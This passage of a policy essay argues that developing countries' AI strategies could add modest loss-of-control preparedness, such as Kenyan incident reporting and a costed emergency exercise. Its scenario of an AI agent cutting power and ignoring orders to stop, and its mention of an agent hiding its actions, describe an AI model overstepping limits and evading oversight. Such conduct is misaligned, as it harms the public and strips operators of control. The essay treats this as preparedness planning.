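A bigger difficulty is that these countries have little leverage over the companies developing frontier AI. If a dangerous system escapes from a laboratory in California, Rwanda's AI policy won't stop it. Abungu and colleagues themselves expect American regulation to be the main way of controlling American companies. A small country that demanded tests before release might get the product later or not at all.

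Countries can gain some leverage by acting together, but they don't need any to prepare for an accident at home. A power company, for example, can keep manual controls without OpenAI's cooperation. Such preparations would do little to reduce the chance of a catastrophe, but they would limit the damage, which is an easier goal for a government to achieve.

Officials also have limited time, and working on runaway AI leaves them less of it for the harms AI already causes locally. UNESCO reports that farming tools in Senegal trained on data from urban, French-speaking areas failed in rural areas and in local languages. A bad recommendation can ruin a family's harvest. There is also a fairness argument, since these countries did little to create the frontier risk and could reasonably ask those who did to pay for managing it.

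Iluobe and Selvan reply that the two kinds of work support each other. Widespread disinformation weakens democratic oversight, which makes it easier for a few people to concentrate power through AI. They also warn against waiting, because infrastructure and standards are hard to change once in place. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that a poor country should study loss of control before fixing its farming tools. Abungu and colleagues describe catastrophic AI as one of several important problems to work on, and don't claim that it is obviously the most important.

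The omission probably matters most in India, which has the engineers, data centres and diplomatic influence to affect what happens elsewhere. In a small country, it matters mainly because nobody has planned for a failure that starts abroad. Governments in either position can address severe risk without putting it ahead of farming or fraud.

### What a modest addition would cost

Kenya already has a law that could support such an addition. Section 40 of its Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act of 2018 requires people who run computer systems to report attacks and other disruptions within 24 hours. Abungu and colleagues cite it as a precedent for making developers report risks. An AI strategy could propose that operators of critical infrastructure must also report any case in which an AI system acts against instructions and staff cannot promptly stop it, even if no harm results.

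The costs below are invented but plausible for a middle-income country. They cover a yearly exercise, because a report is of little use if nobody knows how to act on it.

| Item | Assumption | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two analysts | $30,000 each, including overheads | $60,000 |
| New form in the existing reporting system | One-off | $20,000 |
| Emergency exercise | 40 people for two days at $200 a day each | $16,000 |
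| Total | | $96,000 |

Later years would cost $76,000 each. For comparison, India's "Safe and Trusted AI" programme has somewhat under $500,000 a year. The analysts would be hardest to find, since they might double the size of a small AI team. The companies would also have to train staff to recognise a reportable case.

In the exercise, an AI agent at a power company might start cutting power to districts and ignore an order to stop. Participants would have to find out who can disconnect it, whether the manual controls still work and who warns the hospitals. Much of the plan would also help in a storm or an ordinary cyberattack. Most of the incident reports would also concern ordinary faults, which partly answers the worry about scarce officials.

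This wouldn't catch an agent that hid its actions well, and it would do nothing about biological weapons. But it would move loss of control from "absent" to "acted on" in Kenya's strategy and cost less than a small conference series.

UNESCO is already refining its questionnaire and could make an even easier change by adding a question about who has the authority to order a dangerous AI system offline. Governments that take the assessment before writing their first strategy, as Namibia did, would then have to look for an answer.
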